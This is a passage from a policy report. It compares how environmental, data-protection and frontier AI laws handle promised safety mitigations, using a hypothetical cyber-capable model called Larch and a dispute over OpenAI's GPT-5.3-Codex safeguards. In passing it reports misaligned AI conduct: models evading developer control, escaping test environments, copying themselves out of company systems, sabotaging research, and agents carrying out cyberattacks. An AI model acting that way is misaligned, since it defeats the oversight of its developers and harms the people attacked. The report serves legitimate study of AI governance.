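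Suppose a road would destroy twelve acres of wetland, enough to require a full statement, and the builder promises to restore ten of them. The agency counts the remaining harm as two acres and skips the statement. This can be a good arrangement, because everyone saves time and the builder commits to restoration that NEPA could not have required. Haugrud calls mitigated findings a "somewhat backhanded" way that NEPA has encouraged mitigation. Schroder and Canon (2017) add in *Mitigation & NEPA* that this influence is hard to measure, partly because mitigation is often already built into the proposal an agency studies, and partly because the duty to consider mitigation arguably distorts what applicants propose.

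But if the restoration never happens, the road destroys all twelve acres and nobody has written the statement that would have examined the loss. Kanatas and Smith (2016), in *The Heart of the Matter*, say this is why courts may examine mitigated findings more strictly. Courts have cautioned agencies to rely only on measures that a statute or regulation requires, or that were part of the original proposal, and not on speculative ones. They also often expect the short assessment to discuss mitigation in about as much detail as a full statement would.

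Those rules did not ensure that anyone checked the wetland afterwards. Promised measures weren't always carried out, and agencies sometimes did not monitor the ones that were, or did not publish the results, according to Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011). The White House's Council on Environmental Quality responded on 14 January 2011 with guidance to all federal agencies, *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring*. An agency that relied on mitigation to avoid a full environmental impact statement was to commit to it in the decision document and make it enforceable, for instance as a condition of a permit or grant. It was not to rely on measures it lacked the legal authority or foreseeable resources to secure. It was also to monitor whether the measures were carried out and worked, make the results public, and act if the measures failed while it still had a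 decision to make about the project.

The council's website now lists this guidance, *Appropriate Use of Mitigation and Monitoring*, as withdrawn. The council also repealed its general NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025 (Department of the Interior, 2026), so each agency now works from NEPA itself and its own rules. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the Department of Agriculture's new procedures contained no standards for mitigation.

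English courts were stricter about the same shortcut. In a 2003 case that Tinker and colleagues cite, the court ruled that a planning authority could not excuse a developer from an assessment on the ground that suitable conditions would deal with the significant effects. The authority had to decide whether an assessment was needed before it considered conditions.

Lawmakers would face the same choice in any AI law that set a threshold for closer review. If the threshold applied to Larch with its safeguards on, the developer could promise restricted access and monitoring, report a moderate risk, and avoid outside review. If it later dropped the monitoring, the outside reviewers who might have objected would never have examined the model. Applying the threshold to Larch without its safeguards would prevent this, but then even excellent safeguards would not exempt a developer from review, which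 would weaken one incentive to build them early.

### Data protection in Europe and automated decisions in Canada

European data protection law uses promised mitigations in much the same way. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first write a data protection impact assessment. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026; first published in 2019) lists the assessment's four parts: a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary, the risks to individuals, and measures to reduce those risks. If the risk would remain high despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before it starts. The regulator normally has eight weeks to advise, with six more for complex cases, and can restrict or prohibit the processing.

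That gives the regulator power over the worst cases, but each organisation decides whether its own case is one of them. If it judges its measures sufficient, it never has to consult anyone. Katyal also reports criticism that the law does not require organisations to publish their assessments and does not provide for outside review or public comment.

The EU's AI Act requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a similar assessment for fundamental rights, so it would concern some of Larch's customers more than its developer. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces this assessment partly to data protection practice.

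Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making leaves less to negotiation. It applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire, and the score assigns the system to one of four impact levels. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score depends on how reversible a decision is, how vulnerable the affected people are, how long the effects last and what recourse people have. Each level has a fixed list of duties, and higher levels add peer review, publication and human involvement. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

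A department with a third-level system cannot argue that human involvement is too expensive, as it might under a feasibility test. But the mitigations it promises in the questionnaire can also reduce the safeguards it is required to adopt. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has 15% deducted from its impact score. A system with a raw score of 55%, just inside the third level, would drop to the second, where a human decision is not required.

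Canada's approach also depends on knowing in advance which measures suit each level. That is fairly easy for a system that sorts benefit claims, because a human decision-maker could plausibly correct most of its mistakes. Nobody has an equally dependable list of measures for a model that can find unknown flaws in software.

### A substantive duty for AI

Katyal proposed borrowing from California's environmental law for AI, and recommended that companies make "a substantive, rather than procedural, commitment" in statements about how their algorithms affect people. But Katyal was writing about discrimination, and cited a Californian provision that promises fair treatment for people of all races, cultures and incomes, not the duty to adopt feasible mitigations. A company could endorse the principle of fair treatment and still dispute every particular safeguard.

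In January 2026, Alexander Oldham filed the final text of a more demanding version for frontier developers, a ballot initiative called the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026). He withdrew it before it reached voters (California Secretary of State, 2026). The text invoked the principle that polluters should pay for their pollution. It did not name the California Environmental Quality Act but followed a similar sequence. Developers would assess five kinds of harm, from job losses to loss of human control, and publish a plan to prevent, mitigate or compensate for each. A new state commission could impose obligations only if it showed in writing that they addressed harms from the developer's own systems and were roughly proportional to those harms.

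The two laws differ on feasibility. A county can require a wheel washer that no quarry has installed before, provided the evidence shows that it would work. Outside emergencies, Oldham's commission could delay a developer's next step only if a certified competitor had already shown that better practice was feasible, and it could never delay the whole industry. If every developer protected its weights equally badly, the commission could not delay any of them for that reason. The rule would have pushed weaker companies to catch up with the leader but put little pressure on the leader to improve.

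Both laws also cover projects that change after approval. Under California's environmental act, a review reopens if the project or its surroundings change substantially, or if important new information emerges, but only if an agency still has a decision to make. In England, a developer that wants to vary a condition must make a new application, which may need a new assessment. These rules suit quarries, which change slowly and in plain view. Larch's developer might release a new version every few months, connect the model to new tools in between, and open it to more customers. Attackers could also find a way around the model's refusals even if the developer changed nothing.

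*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) makes the usual recommendation, which is to update the assessment after any material change in the model, its provider or its context. Someone still has to decide which changes are material. Oldham's text set unusually concrete criteria, to apply until the commission wrote its own. They required a new review or notice if a developer weakened a safeguard, added more than five million Californian users within six months, or let a model work for over 24 hours without a human check.

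Another trigger was a 20% improvement on any of several named tests. It was already out of date, because the leading models scored around 90% on one of them, a general-knowledge test called MMLU, and had no room to improve by 20%. The commission could have named harder tests, but it would have had to keep doing so. A developer could also exempt a change by documenting its own reasonable judgement that the change did not materially increase risk, subject to a later audit. This reintroduces the weakness of the mitigated finding, because the company that benefits from avoiding review is the first to decide whether review is needed.

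Dean Ball makes a more fundamental objection in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, arguing that impact assessments plausibly suit older, narrow systems but make almost no sense for general-purpose models. A bank can describe what its lending model will do and to whom, but Larch's developer cannot list every use of Larch. This is a strong argument against assessing a general model use by use, as some state bills on discrimination would require. It has less force against an assessment limited to a few severe harms for which the developer already runs tests, such as attacks on well-defended networks.

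Within that narrower scope, some conditions would still work after the product changes. A rule that only verified customers may use Larch's strongest cyber abilities can apply to every version, just as a wheel-washing condition applies whatever the quarry digs up. The findings behind the conditions would go out of date much sooner. A regulator that accepted Larch's remaining risk in September, because the benefits to defenders outweighed it, would have no basis for assuming that the benefits of a stronger version in December also outweighed its risk.

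Time is the harder constraint. Under California's environmental act, a local agency generally has a year to complete an impact report on a private project, and by then Larch might be several versions out of date. Oldham's commission would have had 45 days to object to an uncertified company's plans. If it missed the deadline, the company could have gone ahead.

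## What frontier AI laws oblige developers to adopt

No American state requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. States therefore cannot attach conditions to a release permit, as a Californian county can to a quarry permit, and those that regulate these models put duties directly on the developer. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, but no official has to judge the model before accepting the statement.

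The duties vary widely in strength. California, New York and Illinois require developers to write a safety framework and follow it. Lawmakers in California and New York also tried to forbid releases that carry an unreasonable risk. The EU requires developers to reduce the risk itself. A bill before the US Congress would have outside experts judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its danger.

### Following one's own framework

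California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects.

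Four of the ten deal directly with mitigation. The framework must describe how the company:

- applies mitigations, based on what its capability assessments found;
- reviews whether those mitigations are adequate when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- uses outside parties to assess how well the mitigations work;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering.

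SB 53 lets the developer define the capability thresholds, choose the safeguards and decide whether they are adequate. It does not require any particular safeguard or set a level to which risk must be reduced. The developer must keep any specific promise it makes, but a vague promise commits it to very little. A court might find a framework too vague to count as describing an approach, but the statute gives the court few criteria for deciding this.

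Two other provisions add some pressure. When it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the steps it took under the framework. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Larch's developer could therefore release the model with weak safeguards, but it could not describe them as strong. The legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but it put this in the law's findings, which explain its purpose, rather than among the duties.

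The rules on changing a framework are equally light. The developer must review it at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law does not set a standard for the justification or forbid a weaker framework. If Larch's developer drops a promise to check customers' identities from its framework on 1 March, releases Larch on 2 March, and publishes the new framework and its justification on 30 March, it has met the deadline. Opponents could argue that the previously published version still bound the company on 2 March, and the law is unclear on this point.

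New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now nearly the same as California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's wording on mitigation and on changes to the framework, including the 30-day deadline. New York's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. This gives New York a somewhat better basis for rejecting an empty framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, but the examples in the text concern reporting and publication, so this power probably does not extend to ordering a particular safeguard. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

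Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its provisions on mitigation and on changing the framework match California's almost word for word and start on 1 January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), singles out the main addition, a yearly audit in which an independent third party reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. An auditor could therefore confirm that Larch's developer met every commitment in its framework, even if it had committed to little.

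### Which dangers the state laws cover

All three laws share a narrow definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by evading the control of its developer or user; or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

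Under that last condition, an attack can count if a criminal gives Larch a target and leaves it to break in alone. It probably does not count if the criminal uses Larch as an expert assistant and approves each step, even if the damage is identical. The laws count expert help with biological weapons but have no matching category for hacking. A developer may still include expert help with hacking in its framework, but on a literal reading these states do not require it to.

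SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have partly filled this gap. Its definition of critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure carried out with precise instructions from a model. The federal bill of July 2026 would also help, by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model must not help to develop or release.

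### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond frameworks. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards before releasing a covered model, and barred release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that the bill also provided for outside audits, a means of shutting models down and clearer legal liability. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it. Newsom agreed that safety protocols were necessary but wrote that the bill might end up "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, was the compromise a year later.

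New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. A separate provision barred deployment that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The developer's written protocol also had to describe "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk if they worked. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the deployment ban first among the differences between the New York and California bills.

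Neither text defined "unreasonable". Courts would probably have borrowed from negligence law, in which a judge or jury weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose that checking customers' identities costs Larch's developer $20 million a year and removes most of the chance of a billion-dollar attack. A state attorney general could argue that releasing Larch without the checks was unreasonable, regardless of the commitments in the developer's framework. The developer would object that it could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable.

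New York dropped its ban on release when it amended its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amended version, which replaced the entire earlier article with the California model, on 27 March 2026. Developers must still publish a written protocol, now called the framework, review it yearly and report incidents within 72 hours. Besides the ban, the amendment removed the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the requirement that protections be reasonable, and a duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

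The first version was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law. According to the dates in the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, that was about 19 March, roughly a week before Hochul signed the replacement. The first version's ban on unreasonably risky releases may therefore technically have been in force for about a week.

The amendment did broaden the law in one respect. Under the earlier text, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Larch's developer would have relied heavily on this clause, because any harm involving Larch would be inflicted by an attacker. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amended act drops this clause. It is now enough that the model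 "materially contributes" to the harm.

None of the three state frontier laws now forbids a release because the risk is unreasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) defended the original New York duties, arguing that they gave the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The advocacy group wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures. General law still offers some recourse, and in November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. But such a lawsuit comes after the harm that a release ban is meant to prevent.

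### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act, unlike the three state laws, requires developers to mitigate the risk itself. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A provider that wrote an honest framework and followed it could still be in breach if it left a serious risk unmitigated.

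Article 55 does not specify how far mitigation must go. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the European Commission that they do so by other adequate means.

A signatory must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again.

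The code clearly covers Larch, since it applies to help given to human attackers as well as attacks by the model alone. The developer would have to show that identity checks, monitoring and protection of the weights reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access in stages. None is compulsory in every case, but the measures the developer chooses must be appropriate to the risk and withstand attempts to defeat them.

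The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the requirement. Suppose that Larch's developer declares the cyber risk unacceptable only if a model can shut down a national power grid without human help. Larch can't do that, so the developer judges the risk acceptable and never restricts access. The EU's AI Office, which receives the framework and a report on each model, could object that the criterion is unjustified, but the outcome would depend on whether its staff had the expertise to win the argument. Even so, the developer would be arguing with a regulator about whether the risk is acceptable, which SB 53 never requires.

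### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill dated 22 July and introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, contains the most explicit standard of any of these texts. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as "risk mitigation adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The comparison must take into account the "probability and magnitude" of both the benefits and the risk.

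To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that Larch brings $4 billion a year in benefits, mostly by helping companies find and repair flaws in their own networks. The feared catastrophe is an attack causing $100 billion in damage. One expert puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 2% and another at 6%. Identity checks and monitoring would cut either figure by 90%, but would also turn away some honest customers and reduce the yearly benefits by $0.3 billion.

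| Estimate and safeguards | Yearly chance of attack | Expected damage | Benefits | Benefits minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate, no safeguards | 2% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Lower estimate, with safeguards | 0.2% | $0.2 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Higher estimate, no safeguards | 6% | $6 billion | $4 billion | -$2 billion |
| Higher estimate, with safeguards | 0.6% | $0.6 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.1 billion |

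On the lower estimate, Larch passes the standard without any safeguards. The identity checks would make the public $1.5 billion a year better off, but the standard does not require them because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A California county reviewing a quarry could not ignore a feasible measure, and under the vetoed SB 1047 a prosecutor could have called the omission unreasonable.

On the higher estimate, Larch fails without safeguards but could pass with weak ones. The break-even point is a 4% chance, so Larch would pass with a crude filter that cost nothing and lowered the chance from 6% to 3.9%, even though $3.9 billion of expected damage a year would remain.

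Whether Larch needs safeguards at all therefore depends on whether the true chance is nearer 2% or 6%, and no existing test can distinguish between the two. An assessor could read the word "ensure" as requiring confidence that the benefits would still outweigh the risk if the more worried expert were right. Larch would then need safeguards on either estimate. But the bill does not specify how confident the assessor must be, and another assessor could reasonably use the best guess.

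The result also depends on which benefits count. Larch's buyers may use it for ordinary programming, translation and medical research as well as network defence. If these uses are together worth $50 billion a year, the benefits exceed the expected damage until the chance of a $100 billion attack reaches 50%. Nobody would call that risk acceptable if the developer could restrict the attack abilities and keep nearly all of the $50 billion. Yet the definition compares the benefits of the whole model with its risk, and does not require the assessor to consider the dangerous ability separately. The result also depends on what Larch is compared with. If a competitor already sells a model nearly as useful, Larch may add only $1 billion in benefits, and it would then fail without safeguards on the lower estimate.

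The comparison leaves out a lot of harm because the bill, like the state laws, counts only single incidents that pass the casualty threshold or the $1 billion damage threshold. If criminals used Larch for 400 separate attacks that each caused $20 million in damage, none of the $8 billion total would count as catastrophic, even though it would be twice the benefits in the table.

The bill also does not specify how to weigh deaths against commercial or scientific gains, or require anyone to multiply probability by magnitude. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected loss, $1 billion, but many people would pay far more to avoid the second. Under the bill's wording, an assessor could defend either treating the two risks alike or giving extra weight to the larger disaster.

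The comparison is still useful because it requires the people who judge a model to consider its value to defenders, which a simple limit on danger would leave out, and requires stronger mitigation as the danger grows. It can also account for new safeguards without an amendment. But because the standard leaves so much to judgment, its effect will depend heavily on who applies it and what happens if a model fails.

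### Who has to meet the standard

The FRONTIER Act applies the standard only to "very large frontier developers", those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Smaller companies above a lower cut-off would have to publish and follow a framework, much as in California.

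No provision expressly requires the very large company to meet the standard. After receiving a critical report, the company has 14 days to send the verifier a description of the steps it "has taken or intends to take" in response. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate, and the company sends a summary of the findings and that opinion to the Commerce Department. The bill penalises a company for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing reports or misrepresenting facts, but not for falling short of acceptable mitigation.

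Suppose the verifier concludes that Larch's benefits do not outweigh its risk and recommends identity checks. The developer replies that it intends to introduce them for new customers next year. The verifier states that this is inadequate. The developer files everything on time, publishes a redacted version and continues to sell Larch. The bill does not clearly make any of this unlawful unless the danger is imminent, in which case the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order.

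The rules for verifiers suggest that the drafters foresaw such a case. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, but not if it spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure was due to the developer not carrying the remedy out. The verifier therefore has a direct stake in getting the judgment right, while the developer mostly faces publicity and any action officials take on the findings. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* likewise describes the standard as the benchmark for the verifier's assessment, not as something the developer must achieve.

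The standard could still come to bind developers in a few ways. One clause refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", which a court might take as evidence that Congress meant developers to act on the recommendations. Another requires the department to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", though it appears among the rules for verifiers and may apply only to them. The most promising route is probably the department's power to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If it required each framework to include a promise to carry out the verifier's recommendations, the duty to comply with the framework would make those recommendations binding. A developer could challenge such a rule as creating a duty that Congress left out, and cite the summary, which describes the department's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Adding a sentence that requires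 very large developers to achieve the standard would remove the doubt.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. A plain ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models does not obviously fall into any of these areas, so a state might be able to keep one. But the state would have much more trouble requiring the outside tests that would show whether a developer had obeyed the ban.

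### The move towards outside standards

The proposals of late 2026 would give developers less freedom to choose their own safeguards. California published its recommendations on 18 November in "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which the state's Government Operations Agency prepared with its emergency services office and outside experts. Licensed verifiers would turn the state's baseline standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

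If the state's baseline required identity checks for anyone using a model to write attack code, Larch could no longer remove them by editing its framework. If the baseline required only "appropriate access controls", the argument over whether Larch's controls were adequate would continue, but a verifier and the state would take part. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's standards for safety, security and transparency would refer to national and international ones, which might bring some of the EU's approach into Californian law. The recommendations it lists do not include a general ban on unreasonably risky releases, so only part of SB 1047 would return.

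Newsom changed his position quickly. He ordered the report in September, after the escapes from test environments, and some of what he asked for had been in the bill he vetoed. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November he said his administration had already drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. If they do not, his successor, Xavier Becerra, may do so. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes supporters of the plan and reports that the governor-elect has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January.

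New York had a similar proposal before the summer's incidents. On 15 May, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored both versions of RAISE, introduced a short bill in the New York State Senate (2026). It would require the state's AI office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. The word "unreasonable" would return to New York law, but as an instruction to a regulator. Developers would know the requirements before a release instead of learning them from a court afterwards, but the public would have to wait for the regulator to write them. The bill went to a committee with no guarantee of a vote.

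In Britain, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* on the same day as Newsom's announcement. The report makes proposals on the safety evidence developers should provide before release. A duty to provide evidence would give Larch's developer a strong reason to add safeguards before release only if an official could delay it after finding the evidence insufficient. Committee reports do not bind the government, which would have to propose legislation to create such a duty.

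### Larch under each law

Suppose the developer's framework promises identity checks for customers who use Larch's attack abilities, and shortly before release the sales team wants to drop the checks. Suppose also that without supervision Larch can carry out an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage, so the risk falls within every law's definition, and that the developer is large enough for every law to apply.

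| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty on mitigation | Can the developer drop the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Follow its own framework | Yes, if it changes the framework and publishes the change with reasons within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts 1 January 2027 | Follow its own framework, which must be detailed | Yes, on the same terms |
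| Illinois SB 315 | Framework duty starts 1 January 2028 | Follow its own framework, with a yearly audit | Yes, on the same terms |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care over safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Only if the remaining risk is reasonable |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Replaced in March 2026 | Implement appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Only if the remaining risk is reasonable |
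| EU AI Act with its code | In force | Mitigate systemic risk; signatories proceed only if they find it acceptable | Only if the risk stays acceptable under criteria it can justify |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Follow its own framework; have a verifier compare benefits with risk | Probably, after changing the framework, but it must answer the verifier's objections |
| California's November recommendations | Not yet law | Meet baseline standards set by the state | Not if the standards require the checks |

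## How mitigation commitments are worded and changed

The three state laws hold Larch's developer mainly to the text of its own framework, so the public's protection depends on how the developer words its commitments and how easily it can change them.

### Five parts of a commitment

A complete mitigation commitment has five parts: the finding that brings it into force (the trigger), the measure the developer must then take, the deadline for having that measure in place, who decides whether the measure is good enough, and the circumstances in which the developer may scale back or end the measure (the exit).

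In developers' frameworks, some versions of each part are vague and others are fairly precise. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's "High" and "Critical" ratings, and from other frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Part | Vague version | More precise version |
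|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI research "substantially accelerating from historical rates" (Google DeepMind, version 3.0) | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" (Google DeepMind, version 2.0) |
| Measure | "appropriate information security standards" (xAI) | Encryption to a named standard, AES-256 GCM (Amazon) |
| Deadline | "act promptly to reduce interim risk" (Anthropic, version 2.2) | "before external deployment" (OpenAI, on biological misuse) |
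| Who decides | "appropriate governance function" (Google DeepMind, version 3.0) | "the CEO or a person designated by them" (OpenAI) |
| Exit | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (Anthropic, version 2.2) | May lower safeguards after a rival's release, but must announce it and stay "more protective" than the rival (OpenAI) |

Precisely worded commitments can still be ambiguous or leave decisions to the company. One of Anthropic's triggers is a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean that AI's abilities improve twice as fast, or only that researchers become twice as productive, and Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it meant AI's abilities. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive the decision-maker. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint, makes recommendations, and a committee of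 the board oversees the process. The board can reverse a decision, but no outside body has to approve one.

The measure is often the weakest part of a mitigation commitment. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It lists possible safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, but says the list is not definitive. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues found no developer's framework with a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

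A commitment for Larch with all five parts might require the developer to check the identity of every customer who uses Larch's attack abilities if the model breaks into a specified test network in any of 20 attempts. The checks would have to be running before the first outside customer gets access, and an outside auditor would have to confirm that they work. The developer could drop the checks only with the auditor's written agreement. If the developer replaced that last condition with "unless circumstances change", the other four parts would lose most of their value.

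### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups, weighted equally, that cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its own decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it handled in an exemplary way. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

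Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that companies are partly choosing to score low. But 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five, and a company with less capable models can make strong commitments without expecting them to constrain it soon.

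The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company with careful staff and a short framework would score badly, and one that ignored its detailed framework would score well. The standard is deliberately ambitious and comes from earlier work led by one of the study's authors. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework. The detailed findings about wording are more useful than the ranking, because anyone can check them against the frameworks.

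Discretionary language was most common in the commitments that would burden developers most. Most frameworks hedged on pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it found the risks material and unjustifiable. None of the twelve companies scored above 50% for a clear policy of stopping when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Companies scored better on having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, with ten scoring at least 50%.

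Developers also left many measures for later, especially for the most dangerous models. Anthropic described its existing safeguards in detail but gave only broad outcomes for the next level. OpenAI specified security for models rated High but not for those rated Critical, and G42 defined deployment measures for its first three levels but not its fourth. Waiting was reasonable because nobody knew which safeguards would work on models that did not yet exist. But it means outsiders cannot judge whether a company is ready until the dangerous model has arrived, when the company is under the most pressure to release it.

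OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is considerably stronger than a promise to work out safeguards later, but its weakness is that OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both weakened them in places. xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in its February 2025 version but dropped the promise in August, when it also often replaced "would" with "may". It removed its draft's specific capability thresholds after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. Google DeepMind dropped numerical benchmarks from some of its triggers and replaced the names of three oversight councils with the "appropriate governance function" in the table.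 Neither company clearly justified its changes, so readers could not tell whether it had learned something or wanted more freedom.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement in February 2026 showed how much can depend on where one phrase is placed. On 5 February OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) for a new programming model. The model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards against misuse.

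The Preparedness Framework also requires High cyber models to have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model takes harmful actions its developer did not intend, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework and thereby violated SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks.

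OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts had confirmed this.

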